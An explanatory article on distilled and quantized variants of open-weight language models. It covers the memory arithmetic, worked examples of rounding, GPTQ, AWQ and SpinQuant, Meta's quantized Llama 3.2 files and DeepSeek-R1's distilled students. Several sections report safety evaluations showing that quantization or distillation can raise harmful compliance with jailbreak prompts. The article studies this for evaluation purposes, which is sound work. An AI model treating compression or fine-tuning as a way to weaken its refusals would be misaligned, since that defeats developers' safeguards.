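# Official distilled and quantized variants of flagship open models

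## Distillation, quantization and what makes a variant official

An open-weight model is a language model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The most capable ones are very large. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters, and few people outside data centres own a machine that could hold it. Developers therefore often publish lighter versions beside the flagship, which they make mainly by distillation or quantization. Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate the large one, while quantization keeps the model's structure but stores its numbers less precisely. Both methods make a model's abilities available on cheaper hardware, but they can also alter behaviour that the developer trained into the original, including its refusal to help with dangerous requests.

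### Why memory decides who can run a model

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, whose values come from training. To produce each token (a word or a piece of one), the computer combines the text so far with these weights, and it needs them all over again for the next token. They therefore have to sit in fast memory, usually that of a graphics processor, or GPU. A machine without enough of it runs the model very slowly or not at all. A simple formula gives the amount:

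memory in bytes = (parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8) + room for the context

Dividing by eight converts bits to bytes. The formula can be checked against Google's largest Gemma 4 model. The model's parameter counts in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) add up to 31.25 billion, excluding a small helper model that speeds up generation. At 16 bits each, they take up 62.5 gigabytes (GB). *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (2026) reports 62.6 GB of weights for the model running on a data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory. At 4.5 bits per weight, which a common "4-bit" format actually uses, the formula gives 17.6 GB. Google's documentation lists 17.5 GB for that version and the technical report lists 19.2 GB, so the formula is accurate to within about 10%.

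The second term is the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for every token so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. The cache grows with the length of the text, and quantizing the weights does not shrink it. *LogToPersona* (2026) estimates that Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, needs 4.1 GB of cache for an input of 29,700 tokens, compared with 2.2 GB for its 4-bit weights. Cache size also depends heavily on the model's design. The much larger Gemma 4 31B needs only 1.1 GB for 32,000 tokens, though with the cache stored at 8 bits.

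Many flagships are mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which use only a few of their parameter blocks for each token. This saves computation but hardly any memory. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token, but all 671 billion must stay in memory because the next token may use different ones. They take up 671 GB at 8 bits per weight and 377 GB at 4.5 bits. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 needs 64 GB at 16 bits and 18 GB at 4.5 bits.

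### Distillation

The term "distillation" goes back to *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which describes how to transfer what a large network, the teacher, has learned to a student network small enough to serve many users. A teacher that classifies pictures gives a probability to every possible answer, including the wrong ones. For a photo of a BMW, the probability of "garbage truck" may be tiny but still many times higher than that of "carrot". A student that learns to match these probabilities learns more than it would from the label "BMW" alone. In a test with handwritten digits, the teacher made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 when trained only on the correct labels and 74 when it also learned to match the teacher's probabilities.

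With language models, a developer can also train the student to reproduce text the teacher writes, without using the teacher's probabilities. DeepSeek did this with about 800,000 samples produced with R1. Each student's starting model was a finished checkpoint (a saved state of a model) from Alibaba's Qwen family or Meta's Llama family. DeepSeek reports that small models reasoned better after this training than after reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) applied to them directly.

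### Quantization, with an example by hand

A 4-bit copy of a model replaces each 16-bit weight, which can take 65,536 values, with the nearest of sixteen available values. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) describes such a copy as taking up about a quarter of the space and being nearly as capable. Post-training quantization (PTQ) rounds the weights of a finished model, often with a single command. Quantization-aware training (QAT) simulates the rounding during extra training so that the model can adapt to it. Distillation and quantization can overlap. For the QAT versions of Gemma 3, Google used the unquantized model's probabilities as the training target, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), so the model was the teacher for its own quantized version.

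Suppose a model has four weights: 0.12, −0.50, 0.33 and 0.07. A signed 4-bit integer can hold any whole number from −8 to 7, so the weights need a common scale that maps them onto that range. *Signed Symmetric Quantization for Few-Bit Integers* (Colbert, Dash and colleagues, 2026) describes a common rule for setting the scale, which is to divide the largest magnitude by eight. For these weights, the scale is 0.50 ÷ 8 = 0.0625. The computer divides each weight by the scale, rounds to the nearest whole number and stores the result. To use the weight later, it multiplies the stored integer by the scale.

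| Original weight | Weight ÷ 0.0625 | Stored integer | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.92 | 2 | 0.1250 | +0.0050 |
| −0.50 | −8.00 | −8 | −0.5000 | 0 |
| 0.33 | 5.28 | 5 | 0.3125 | −0.0175 |
| 0.07 | 1.12 | 1 | 0.0625 | −0.0075 |

Rounding changes a weight by at most half a step, here 0.03125. A second kind of error occurs when a weight needs an integer outside the available range. If the largest weight had been +0.50, it would have needed the integer 8, but the computer would have stored 7, the largest available, and restored 0.4375. Colbert and colleagues avoid this by making the scale negative in such cases. Another common rule, used in *Oscillations Make Neural Networks Robust to Quantization* (2025), divides by seven instead, so no weight is clipped, but every step is slightly wider. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (2021) treats this as the basic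 trade-off in choosing a scale, since a larger scale clips fewer extreme values but rounds the others more coarsely.

A single extreme weight can make the other weights that share its scale less accurate. If a fifth weight of −5.00 joins the four above, the scale becomes 0.625, so 0.12 and 0.07 both round to zero and 0.33 becomes 0.625. Practical formats therefore give each small group of weights its own scale. Q4_0, a format of llama.cpp, a free program many people use to run models on personal computers, stores one 16-bit scale for every 32 weights. With 4 bits for each weight, a group takes 144 bits, which gives the 4.5 bits per weight in the memory estimates above.

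### Official variants and community conversions

An official variant is a distilled or quantized version of a released model, called the parent, that the parent's developer publishes. Google's 4-bit files for Gemma 3 are official variants, and so are the compact Gemma 4 files for phones and consumer graphics cards that Google announced in *Gemma 4 QAT models*. A community conversion is a quantized version that someone else makes and publishes. For example, the company Unsloth offers conversions of Gemma 4 in GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp.

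Official and unofficial variants can look much alike on Hugging Face, the website where most people download open-weight models. Publishers there can name the model theirs is derived from, and Hugging Face's guide *Model Cards* lists four relations: adapter, merge, quantized and finetune. These don't show whether the publisher also made the parent model, so readers have to check the account name. None of the four is meant for linking a distilled model to its teacher. Hugging Face also advises publishers to document how a quantized version's performance differs from the original's.

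A small model that a developer trains independently is not a variant, even when it shares a brand with a larger one. Google trained Gemma 4 12B from scratch on its own architecture, so it is a sibling of the 31B model. Other cases are less clear-cut. Outside developers made *TinyR1 32B Preview* (2025) by further training DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, so it is derived from an official variant but is not one itself. Google also publishes the weights from its QAT process in unquantized form so that others can convert them to more formats. A file that someone else makes from those weights is a community conversion, even though Google did the training.

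The distinction matters because a test result applies to the specific file tested. Kaya made several 4-bit builds of Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model, and tested them with jailbreaks, prompts written to get a model past its refusals. The default build from the tool mlx-lm fulfilled 34.8 percent of them, compared with 45.0 percent for the 16-bit original. A llama.cpp build from the same weights showed no such shift.

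### How models learn to refuse, and how researchers measure it

After its first round of training, a model only continues text. Developers then usually train it on example requests with good replies, some of which decline the request. They usually follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own replies and is trained to favour those that score higher. For the safety part of that score, DeepSeek trained a separate model on 106,000 prompts with replies labelled safe or unsafe (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). Each developer decides what counts as unsafe. Google's policies for Gemma 4 cover child sexual abuse material, hate speech and instructions for dangerous activities, among other things.

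This training leaves a tendency to refuse in the same weights that hold the model's skills, so there is no separate refusal file to copy unchanged into a variant. DeepSeek also distinguishes the model's own safety from its safety when combined with an external risk control system, which people who download the weights don't get.

To measure the tendency, researchers send a model a fixed list of harmful requests and label every reply. The refusal rate is the share of requests the model declines, and the harmful compliance rate is the share it fulfils. The two may not add up to 100 percent, because some replies are evasive or incoherent. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) tested the very small Qwen3-1.7B on 450 harmful requests. At 4 bits, its harmful compliance rate rose from 57 to 78 percent, but 42 percent of the 4-bit replies were so repetitive that the researchers counted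 them as incoherent. Since 78 and 42 percent add up to 120 percent, at least about a fifth of the replies must have counted as both fulfilled and incoherent, and those replies probably pose little danger.

The results therefore depend heavily on who labels the replies. The simplest method searches for stock phrases such as "I cannot". Most of the recent studies have another language model judge each request and reply. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, gave 11,470 replies to a second judge model, which agreed with the first on 89.9 percent. Two judge models can make the same mistakes, however. Kaya hand-labelled 800 replies from tests that forced the model to open with compliant words, and agreed with the judge model on 78 to 90 percent of them, depending on the model under test. For Qwen2.5-3B, the judge labelled 21 percent of replies harmful and Kaya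 38 percent, largely because they differed on how to label replies that broke off early. Such differences make rates from different studies hard to compare. Comparing a parent and its variant with the same judge and prompts is more reliable.

A higher refusal rate is not always an improvement. The Llama build that complied with fewer jailbreaks also refused more harmless requests written in the same style. Careful studies therefore include harmless prompts to check whether a model has only become more reluctant to answer.

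### Why skills can survive when refusals do not

Developers and users mostly test a compressed model's skills, which are a poor guide to whether it still refuses harmful requests. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), a 4-bit Qwen2.5-7B lost 1.7 percent of its accuracy on medical exam questions, while its refusal rate on harmful medical requests fell from 37.3 to 30.7 percent. Kadadekar examined 51 combinations of model and precision. In nine, text quality stayed within two percentage points of the original while the refusal rate fell by at least ten points.

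Part of the explanation is probably that refusal is concentrated in the first few tokens of a reply, as earlier research that Kaya cites found. If "I can't" and "Sure" are almost equally likely openings, a slight change in the weights can switch which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply tends to follow from the opening. The same change wouldn't alter the model's answer to an exam question if the right answer was much more likely than the others.

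Researchers have also looked for refusal inside the network. Some earlier work traced it to a single direction in the model's internal activity, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found a shared core of features plus others specific to certain kinds of refusal. So far this has not helped predict which variants will change. Kadadekar found the refusal direction almost intact in every quantized model tested, including those whose refusals had collapsed. In Kaya's tests, builds whose behaviour had not changed moved along that direction too. For now, checking whether a variant still refuses requires sending it harmful requests and reading the replies.

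Distillation can interfere with refusals more directly than quantization, because it trains the model's weights on new text. DeepSeek warns that further fine-tuning of a public model could compromise its safety protections.

### A distilled model has two parents

A quantized variant should be compared with the same model before quantization. A distilled variant has two parents, its teacher and its starting model, and they may refuse very different requests. Suppose the teacher declines 60 of 100 harmful requests, the starting model 90 and the distilled student 70. The student is more cautious than its teacher but much less cautious than its starting model, so the claim that it "keeps the parent's safety" is true only if "parent" means the teacher.

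Of DeepSeek's six students, only the largest, with 70 billion parameters, began from an "Instruct" model, one that its developer had already trained to follow instructions and to decline some of them. The other five began from models without that label. The 8-billion-parameter Llama student, for instance, began from the base version of Llama 3.1, which has little refusal behavior to preserve. A tester might reasonably compare this student with Meta's Instruct version of the same size, as DeepSeek did when it reported that its students outperform their "original instruction-tuned counterparts". But if the student refused less often, that would not show that distillation had removed anything, because the Instruct version is neither its teacher nor its starting model.

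## 2023 to 2024: from community conversions to Meta's quantized Llama

When Meta released its early Llama models in 2023, it published 16-bit weights and left it to others to make them smaller. Many volunteers did, and they uploaded the results for anyone to use. This was still happening in October 2024, when Meta described "grassroots developers" who were quantizing its newest small models, often losing some accuracy, in *Introducing quantized Llama models with increased speed and a reduced memory footprint* (2024).

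### Why outsiders could do the work

Post-training quantization needs the published weights, a little sample text and not much computing. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) quantized OPT-175B, a 175-billion-parameter model from Meta, in about four hours on a single GPU with 80 GB of memory. Models with one to three billion parameters took minutes. OPT-175B takes up 350 GB at 16 bits, but the program loads one block of layers at a time, so it can quantize a model too large to run at full precision on the same machine. The only data used were 128 excerpts of 2,048 tokens each from randomly chosen websites.

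Running quantized models required special software, and outsiders wrote much of that too. *AWQ* (Lin, Tang et al., 2023) mentions llama.cpp, exllama and GPTQ-for-LLaMA, all of which could run 4-bit models. A model developer who wanted to support every such program would have had to maintain several sets of files, which is probably one reason many published only the 16-bit original.

### Rounding to nearest, and GPTQ's correction

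The simplest method is rounding, as in the four-weight example above. Researchers usually measure the resulting loss in quality with perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

Plain rounding works well at 8 bits but less well at 4. Frantar and colleagues found that rounding to 4 bits raised OPT-175B's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 8.34 to 10.54, which is worse than the 16-bit OPT-13B, a model less than a tenth of the size. OPT-66B's perplexity rose from 9.34 to 110. At 3 bits, OPT-175B was unusable, with a perplexity of about 7,300.

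GPTQ also rounds, but it adjusts the remaining weights to make up for each error. It handles one layer at a time. A layer multiplies its inputs X by a matrix of weights W, and GPTQ looks for quantized weights Ŵ that change the layer's output as little as possible:

minimize ‖WX − ŴX‖²

The inputs come from running the sample text through the model. GPTQ rounds one column of weights, works out the resulting error, and shifts the weights it has not rounded yet so that they cancel as much of the error as they can. Then it rounds the next column, shift included, and continues to the end of the layer. When a weight w becomes quant(w), the shift in the remaining weights is

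δ = −(w − quant(w)) ÷ [H⁻¹]qq × (column q of H⁻¹), where H = 2XXᵀ

Here q is the position of the weight, and H describes how strongly the layer's inputs rise and fall together.

Suppose weights must be rounded to whole numbers, and two of them are 1.4 and 2.3. Plain rounding gives 1 and 2. Both are too small, so their errors add up whenever both inputs are large. If the inputs have unit strength and a correlation of 0.9, GPTQ rounds 1.4 to 1 and adds 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 to the other weight, which becomes 2.66 and rounds to 3. Although 3 is further from 2.3 than 2 is, the average squared error of the output falls from 0.466 to 0.146. If the inputs were uncorrelated, GPTQ would not adjust the second weight.

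An earlier method, Optimal Brain Quantization, also passed errors on, but it chose the best weight to round next separately for every row of the matrix, which took far too long on large models. Frantar and colleagues noticed that a fixed order works almost as well. It lets all rows share the same calculations with H, which made their method fast enough for models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

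With GPTQ, the 4-bit OPT-175B had a perplexity of 8.37, almost the same as the original's 8.34. At 3 bits, it rose only to 8.68. The 3-bit weights took up about 63 GB, and the cache for 2,048 tokens another 9 GB, so the model ran on one 80 GB GPU instead of five. Quantization hurt small models more. At 4 bits, the perplexity of OPT-125M rose by 13 percent, compared with 0.4 percent for OPT-175B. This is a problem for phones, which can only hold small models.

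### AWQ protects the weights that matter most

GPTQ's corrections depend on the sample text because they use the correlations between inputs that it produces. Lin and colleagues tested this dependence by calibrating a 3-bit OPT-6.7B on medical abstracts and measuring its perplexity on emails from the energy company Enron, then doing the reverse. With GPTQ, perplexity was 2.3 to 4.9 points higher than when the model was calibrated and tested on the same kind of text. With their own method, AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization), it was only 0.5 to 0.6 points higher.

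AWQ is based on the observation that a few weights matter much more than the rest. Plain rounding to 3 bits raised the perplexity of OPT-6.7B from 10.86 to 23.54. Lin and colleagues then kept 1 percent of the model's channels at 16 bits, where a channel is all the weights that multiply the same input. Keeping the channels with the largest weights barely improved perplexity, to 22.37. Keeping those with the largest inputs, or activations, lowered it to 11.39, because large inputs magnify the errors in the weights they multiply.

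Mixing 16-bit and 3-bit weights in one matrix is inconvenient for hardware, so AWQ instead protects the important channels by multiplying their weights by a factor s before rounding and dividing the matching inputs by s, which leaves the product unchanged. The rounding error stays about the same size on average, but dividing the inputs by s shrinks its effect on the output.

Suppose the largest magnitude in a group of weights is 0.50 and the step between available values is therefore 0.0625. A weight of 0.09 rounds to 0.0625, an error of 0.0275. If the weight is first doubled to 0.18, it rounds to 0.1875, and halving that gives 0.09375, an error of 0.00375. The error doesn't shrink this much for every weight, but the average error halves.

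Too large a factor can hurt accuracy, because the scaled weight can become the largest in its group, which widens the step for all the others. For OPT-6.7B, perplexity rose from 11.92 with a factor of 2 to 12.36 with a factor of 4. In each layer, AWQ therefore sets each channel's factor to the average size of its input raised to a power α, tries values of α between 0 (no scaling) and 1, and keeps the one that changes the layer's output least.

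In Lin and colleagues' tests on Llama 2, AWQ did best throughout, though the methods were close at 4 bits. Each group of 128 weights had its own scale, which greatly helps plain rounding.

| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 16-bit original | Plain rounding | GPTQ | AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B at 4 bits | 5.47 | 5.73 | 5.69 | 5.60 |
| Llama 2 7B at 3 bits | 5.47 | 6.66 | 6.43 | 6.24 |
| Llama 2 70B at 4 bits | 3.32 | 3.46 | 3.42 | 3.41 |
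| Llama 2 70B at 3 bits | 3.32 | 3.98 | 3.88 | 3.74 |

A small change in perplexity can accompany a larger change in what a model can do. CodeLlama-7B, a programming model, solved 38.5 percent of a set of Python tasks at the first attempt, compared with 32.0 percent after 4-bit GPTQ and 40.6 percent after AWQ. Frantar and colleagues, who developed GPTQ, called for a thorough study of side effects, particularly bias.

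Both methods also made models faster. When a GPU serves a single user, it spends more time reading the weights from memory than doing arithmetic, and weights a quarter of the size take about a quarter of the time to read. Lin and colleagues measured speedups of more than three times, and ran a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 at 30 tokens per second on a laptop GPU with 8 GB of memory. Developers have kept using these methods. *On-Device Qwen2.5* (2025) applied AWQ to a model for a small circuit board, and *G²PTQ* (2026) uses GPTQ as a baseline for newer techniques.

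### The GGUF ladder

GGUF models for llama.cpp usually come in several precisions. Unsloth's *Llama 3.2 3B Instruct GGUF* offers one of Meta's small models at 16, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 bits. The number after the Q in a file's name gives the approximate bits per weight, and the rest identifies the packing scheme. Q4_0, the simplest scheme, uses one scale per block of 32 weights. The K schemes group small blocks into larger ones and also quantize the blocks' scales.

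The ratings below come from *Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct GGUF Models*, a community guide to choosing among such files. The sizes are calculated from the model's 3.21 billion parameters and leave out the quantization scales, so real files are somewhat larger (about 1.8 GB for Q4_0).

| Level | Bits per weight | Size of the weights | Precision rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16 | 6.4 GB | Highest |
| Q8_0 | 8 | 3.2 GB | High |
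| Q6_K | 6 | 2.4 GB | Medium |
| Q4_K | 4 | 1.6 GB | Medium low |
| Q4_0 | 4 | 1.6 GB | Low |
| IQ3_XS | 3 | 1.2 GB | Very low |

Each further reduction in bits saves less memory but loses more accuracy. Going from 16 to 8 bits saves 3.2 GB, while going from 3 to 2 bits saves only 0.4 GB. Lin and colleagues' results give an idea of the accuracy loss, although they are for AWQ and not for GGUF files. OPT-6.7B's perplexity rose from 10.86 at 16 bits to 11.39 at 3 bits and 15.71 at 2 bits, even with AWQ and GPTQ combined for the 2-bit version. For the smaller OPT-1.3B, the figures were 14.62, 16.32 and 35.71.

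### The first quantized files from developers

Some developers published low-precision files early on. THUDM, a research group at Tsinghua University in Beijing, made a 4-bit version of its 6.2-billion-parameter Chinese and English chat model. The repository for *ChatGLM-6B-INT4* (2023) dates from 19 March 2023, and its documentation lists a minimum of 6 GB of GPU memory. The 16-bit weights alone would take more than 12 GB.

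Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen-7B-Chat on 3 August 2023 and an official 4-bit version on 21 August. It made the 4-bit version with AutoGPTQ, a public implementation of GPTQ and the same kind of tool that volunteers used. The team added 8-bit versions in October, and by the end of November the range went up to 72 billion parameters. To generate 2,048 tokens, the 72-billion-parameter model needed 145 GB of memory on two data-centre GPUs at 16 bits, but only 49 GB at 4 bits, which fits on one.

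Qwen also published scores for its quantized files on a wider range of tests than most volunteers could run. The documentation for Qwen's 4-bit 7B model reports no significant loss of performance. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 55.8 to 55.1, but its score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell from 37.2 to 29.9. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the model solved 12 fewer, while the 14B model solved three more after quantization. The 7B result may be partly chance, but a user who wanted the model for programming would have had reason to check.

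The same documentation shows that using fewer bits doesn't always make a model faster. The 4-bit model generated about 50 tokens per second, compared with 41 for the original, but the 8-bit model generated only 37.

Meta's quantized version of its largest model was meant for data centres. In July 2024 the company released Llama 3.1 405B together with a version in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. The model's 405 billion weights take up 810 GB at 16 bits, too much for a server with eight 80 GB GPUs, but only about 405 GB at 8 bits, which fits and leaves room for the cache.

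### Meta's quantized Llama 3.2

On 24 October 2024, Meta published quantized versions of Llama 3.2 1B and 3B for phones, a month after releasing the originals. The originals were themselves partly distilled. According to ModelCloud's *Llama3.2-1B-Instruct*, which reproduces Meta's model card, Meta trained them using the output probabilities of the larger Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as targets.

There were four files, because Meta quantized each size with two different recipes. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* specifies that the company did this only for the Instruct models and cut the maximum context from 128,000 tokens to 8,000 to save memory. All four files use the same number formats:

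- The main weight matrices have 4-bit weights, with one scale for every 32 weights.
- The inputs to these matrices are 8-bit numbers. The phone computes a new scale for each token as it runs the model.
- The embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers, and the classification layer, which turns numbers back into token probabilities, have 8-bit weights.

GPTQ and AWQ as described above quantize the weights and leave the activations at 16 bits. Quantizing both lets the phone's processor multiply small integers instead of 16-bit floats, but extreme activations then become a problem, just as extreme weights are.

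### QLoRA: training with the rounding switched on

Meta's more accurate recipe starts from the BF16 checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example requests and replies. Meta then proceeds in three steps:

1. It repeats the supervised fine-tuning with quantization-aware training, which simulates the rounding. A tiny change in a weight usually leaves its rounded value the same, which would give the training nothing to go on, so QAT methods use an approximate slope for the rounding step.
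2. It freezes the resulting model and adds LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adaptors, small extra matrices whose output is added to that of the frozen layers. The adaptors stay in BF16, and another round of supervised fine-tuning teaches them to make up for remaining errors.
3. It trains the model and the adaptors together with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of replies and makes the better one more likely.

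Meta calls the result QLoRA, after an earlier method that also attached adapters to a quantized model. These files branch off from a checkpoint partway through post-training and go through their own final stages, so they are not strictly compressed copies of the released Instruct models.

An outsider would struggle to repeat this. The checkpoint lies between the base and Instruct models that Meta published, and the extra rounds use the same data as the original post-training, which includes examples written by Meta's contractors. Someone else could run QAT on a public set of instructions, but that would also shift the model's behavior toward that data, including how it responds to harmful requests. Computing power is a smaller obstacle. According to the model card that ModelCloud reproduces, the QLoRA training took about 1,300 GPU hours for the 1B model and 1,600 for the 3B model. Training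 the original 1B model took 370,000 GPU hours.

### SpinQuant: rotating the outliers away

SpinQuant, Meta's other recipe, needs neither the private data nor the intermediate checkpoint. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) developed it at Meta to deal with extreme values, or outliers. It multiplies the activations by a rotation matrix, which spreads each outlier over many values.

For example, a simple rotation turns the four activations 10, 1, −1 and 0 into 5, 4, 6 and 5 by adding and subtracting them in four different combinations and halving the results. The largest value drops from 10 to 6, so the steps between available values can be 40 percent smaller. No information is lost, because reversing the rotation recovers the original numbers.

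The model's output stays the same because SpinQuant applies the opposite rotation to the weights. If R is the rotation and R⁻¹ its reverse, then

(xR)(R⁻¹W) = xW

for any activations x and weights W. The difference appears only after rounding, since xR and R⁻¹W have fewer extreme values than x and W. SpinQuant can multiply the main rotations into the stored weights in advance, so they cost nothing when the model runs. For very low precision it adds others that the device has to compute as it goes.

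Any rotation would keep the output intact, but some prepare a model for rounding much better than others. Liu and colleagues tried 100 random rotations on Llama 2 7B, with weights and activations both at 4 bits. Average accuracy on reasoning tests differed by 13 points between the best and the worst. SpinQuant therefore learns its rotations. With the weights fixed, it adjusts the rotation matrices in 100 small steps so that the quantized model predicts a sample of text as well as possible. The learned rotations beat all 100 random ones.

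For the phone models, Meta learned SpinQuant's rotations from 800 samples of WikiText-2, a public collection of Wikipedia articles, and then applied GPTQ to the rotated weights with 128 samples from the same collection. This took 1.7 GPU hours for the 1B model and 2.4 for the 3B model. Meta published the code so that developers could quantize their own fine-tuned Llama models the same way. The company says all four files meet the same safety requirements as the originals, although it used only Wikipedia text for SpinQuant and none of its safety data.

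### Speed, memory and accuracy on a phone

Meta tested the files on a OnePlus 12, an Android phone. Averaged over all four, the model files were 56 percent smaller and used 41 percent less memory. They generated text 2.5 times as fast and read prompts 4.2 times as fast. The figures for each file come from the model card:

| Model | Tokens generated per second | File size (MB) | Memory in use (MB) |
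|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, BF16 | 19.2 | 2,358 | 3,185 |
| 1B, SpinQuant | 50.2 | 1,083 | 1,921 |
| 1B, QLoRA | 45.8 | 1,127 | 2,255 |
| 3B, BF16 | 7.6 | 6,129 | 7,419 |
| 3B, SpinQuant | 19.7 | 2,435 | 3,726 |
| 3B, QLoRA | 18.5 | 2,529 | 4,060 |

Purely 4-bit files would be about 72 percent smaller than the originals. Meta's files shrank less, partly because some layers stay at 8 bits. Those layers make up a larger share of the 1B model.

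The phone could already run the 3B model at 16 bits, but slowly and with more than 7 GB of memory. After quantization, the 3B model ran about as fast as the unquantized 1B model and took up only slightly more storage, though it needed 17 to 27 percent more memory. It was also much more capable, with the QLoRA version scoring 62.4 on MMLU, compared with 49.3 for the 1B model in BF16.

How much accuracy each recipe cost depended on the task. Meta also tested plain PTQ for comparison but did not release those files.

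| Model and test | BF16 | Plain PTQ | SpinQuant | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, knowledge (MMLU) | 49.3 | 43.3 | 47.3 | 49.0 |
| 1B, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 44.4 | 33.1 | 40.6 | 46.5 |
| 1B, following instructions (IFEval) | 59.5 | 51.5 | 58.4 | 55.6 |
| 1B, using software tools (BFCL V2) | 25.7 | 14.3 | 15.9 | 23.7 |
| 3B, knowledge (MMLU) | 63.4 | 60.5 | 62.0 | 62.4 |
| 3B, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 77.7 | 72.9 | 75.7 | 77.9 |
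| 3B, following instructions (IFEval) | 77.4 | 73.9 | 73.5 | 75.9 |
| 3B, using software tools (BFCL V2) | 67.0 | 53.4 | 60.1 | 63.5 |

QLoRA came closest to the original on most of these tests and scored slightly higher in mathematics. The extra training may explain that gain, since rounding can't. SpinQuant recovered much of what plain PTQ lost in knowledge and mathematics, but it did little for the 1B model's tool-use score, which stayed almost 10 points below the original's. The 1B model also lost more than the 3B model on most tests, in line with what Frantar and colleagues had seen in the OPT family.

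Meta built the files for ExecuTorch, software for running models on phones and other small devices, and this limited who could use them. On 29 October, five days after the release, a user posted *excited to try this, HF format when?* (2024) on the 3B QLoRA model's Hugging Face page, asking for a version that would work with Hugging Face's software. The same user asked again in December. People who wanted to run the model in llama.cpp on a personal computer could use community conversions such as Unsloth's.

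## January to May 2025: reasoning distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 together with six distilled models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It had trained these smaller models to work through a problem at length before answering, as R1 does. Meta's quantized Llama files, by contrast, had made two small models easier to run without adding new abilities. R1's license also allows others to distill the model, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*.

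### The training data

DeepSeek's training set combined about 600,000 reasoning samples with about 200,000 samples covering writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks. To produce the reasoning samples, DeepSeek gave a model problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic, had it write several solutions to each, and kept only the correct ones. A program checked many of the answers. For others, DeepSeek had its earlier model DeepSeek-V3 compare the solution with a reference answer. It also threw out solutions that mixed languages or were hard to read. Many of the other 200,000 samples came from the data DeepSeek had used to train V3.

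| Type of sample | Number | Average length in tokens | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 56% |
| Programming | 211,129 | 7,436 | 36% |
| Other science and engineering | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 1% |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 6% |
| Total | 804,745 | 5,355 | 100% |

The last column is derived from the two before it. General samples make up 22 percent of the set but only 6 percent of its text, because the reasoning samples are much longer. DeepSeek lists no separate category for harmful requests, which is relevant to the students' safety. The whole set comes to about 4.3 billion tokens. That is a lot for fine-tuning, but DeepSeek had trained R1's base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 3,400 times as much.

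Strictly speaking, the finished R1 did not write the reasoning samples. DeepSeek trained R1 in four steps:

1. Fine-tuning on a few thousand example solutions.
2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems.
3. Fine-tuning on the 800,000 samples.
4. More reinforcement learning, which towards the end also rewarded helpful and harmless replies.

The model from step 2 generated the reasoning samples for step 3. The students went through only step 3, so they learned from the same data as R1 but did not get the final round of training, which included safety training.

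### The loss

DeepSeek used supervised fine-tuning for all six students, and the usual loss for this is cross-entropy. A loss is a number that measures how badly a model is doing, and training adjusts the weights to lower it. For one sample, the cross-entropy loss is

L(θ) = −(1/T) × Σ log pθ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1 to T

Here x is the problem, y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the teacher's solution, and pθ is the probability that the student, with weights θ, assigns to the next token of that solution.

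Suppose a solution has only three tokens, and the student gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The loss is the average of their negative logarithms (0.11, 0.69 and 2.30), which is 1.03. Most of it comes from the last token, so training mainly makes that token more likely. The same happens across the thousands of tokens in a real solution. Some of those tokens belong to passages that check an earlier step, find a mistake and start again, so the student learns to write such passages too.

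DeepSeek trained each student on the data two or three times over, in batches of 64 and with a maximum length of 32,768 tokens. The learning rate, which controls how much each batch changes the weights, started five times higher for the 1.5B student than for the 70B one. DeepSeek expected reinforcement learning to improve the students substantially, but left that to other researchers because it mainly wanted to show what distillation could do.

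### Scores in early 2025

DeepSeek tested the student models on problems with checkable answers. AIME is an American mathematics competition for high-school students, with 30 problems a year. MATH-500 contains easier competition problems, GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench and Codeforces use problems from programming contests. For AIME, DeepSeek ran each model 64 times on every problem and averaged the results. All scores except the Codeforces ratings are percentages.

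| Model | Starting model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B student | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 954 |
| 7B student | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 1,189 |
| 8B student | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 | 1,205 |
| 14B student | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 | 1,481 |
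| 32B student | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 1,691 |
| 70B student | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 1,633 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 2,029 |
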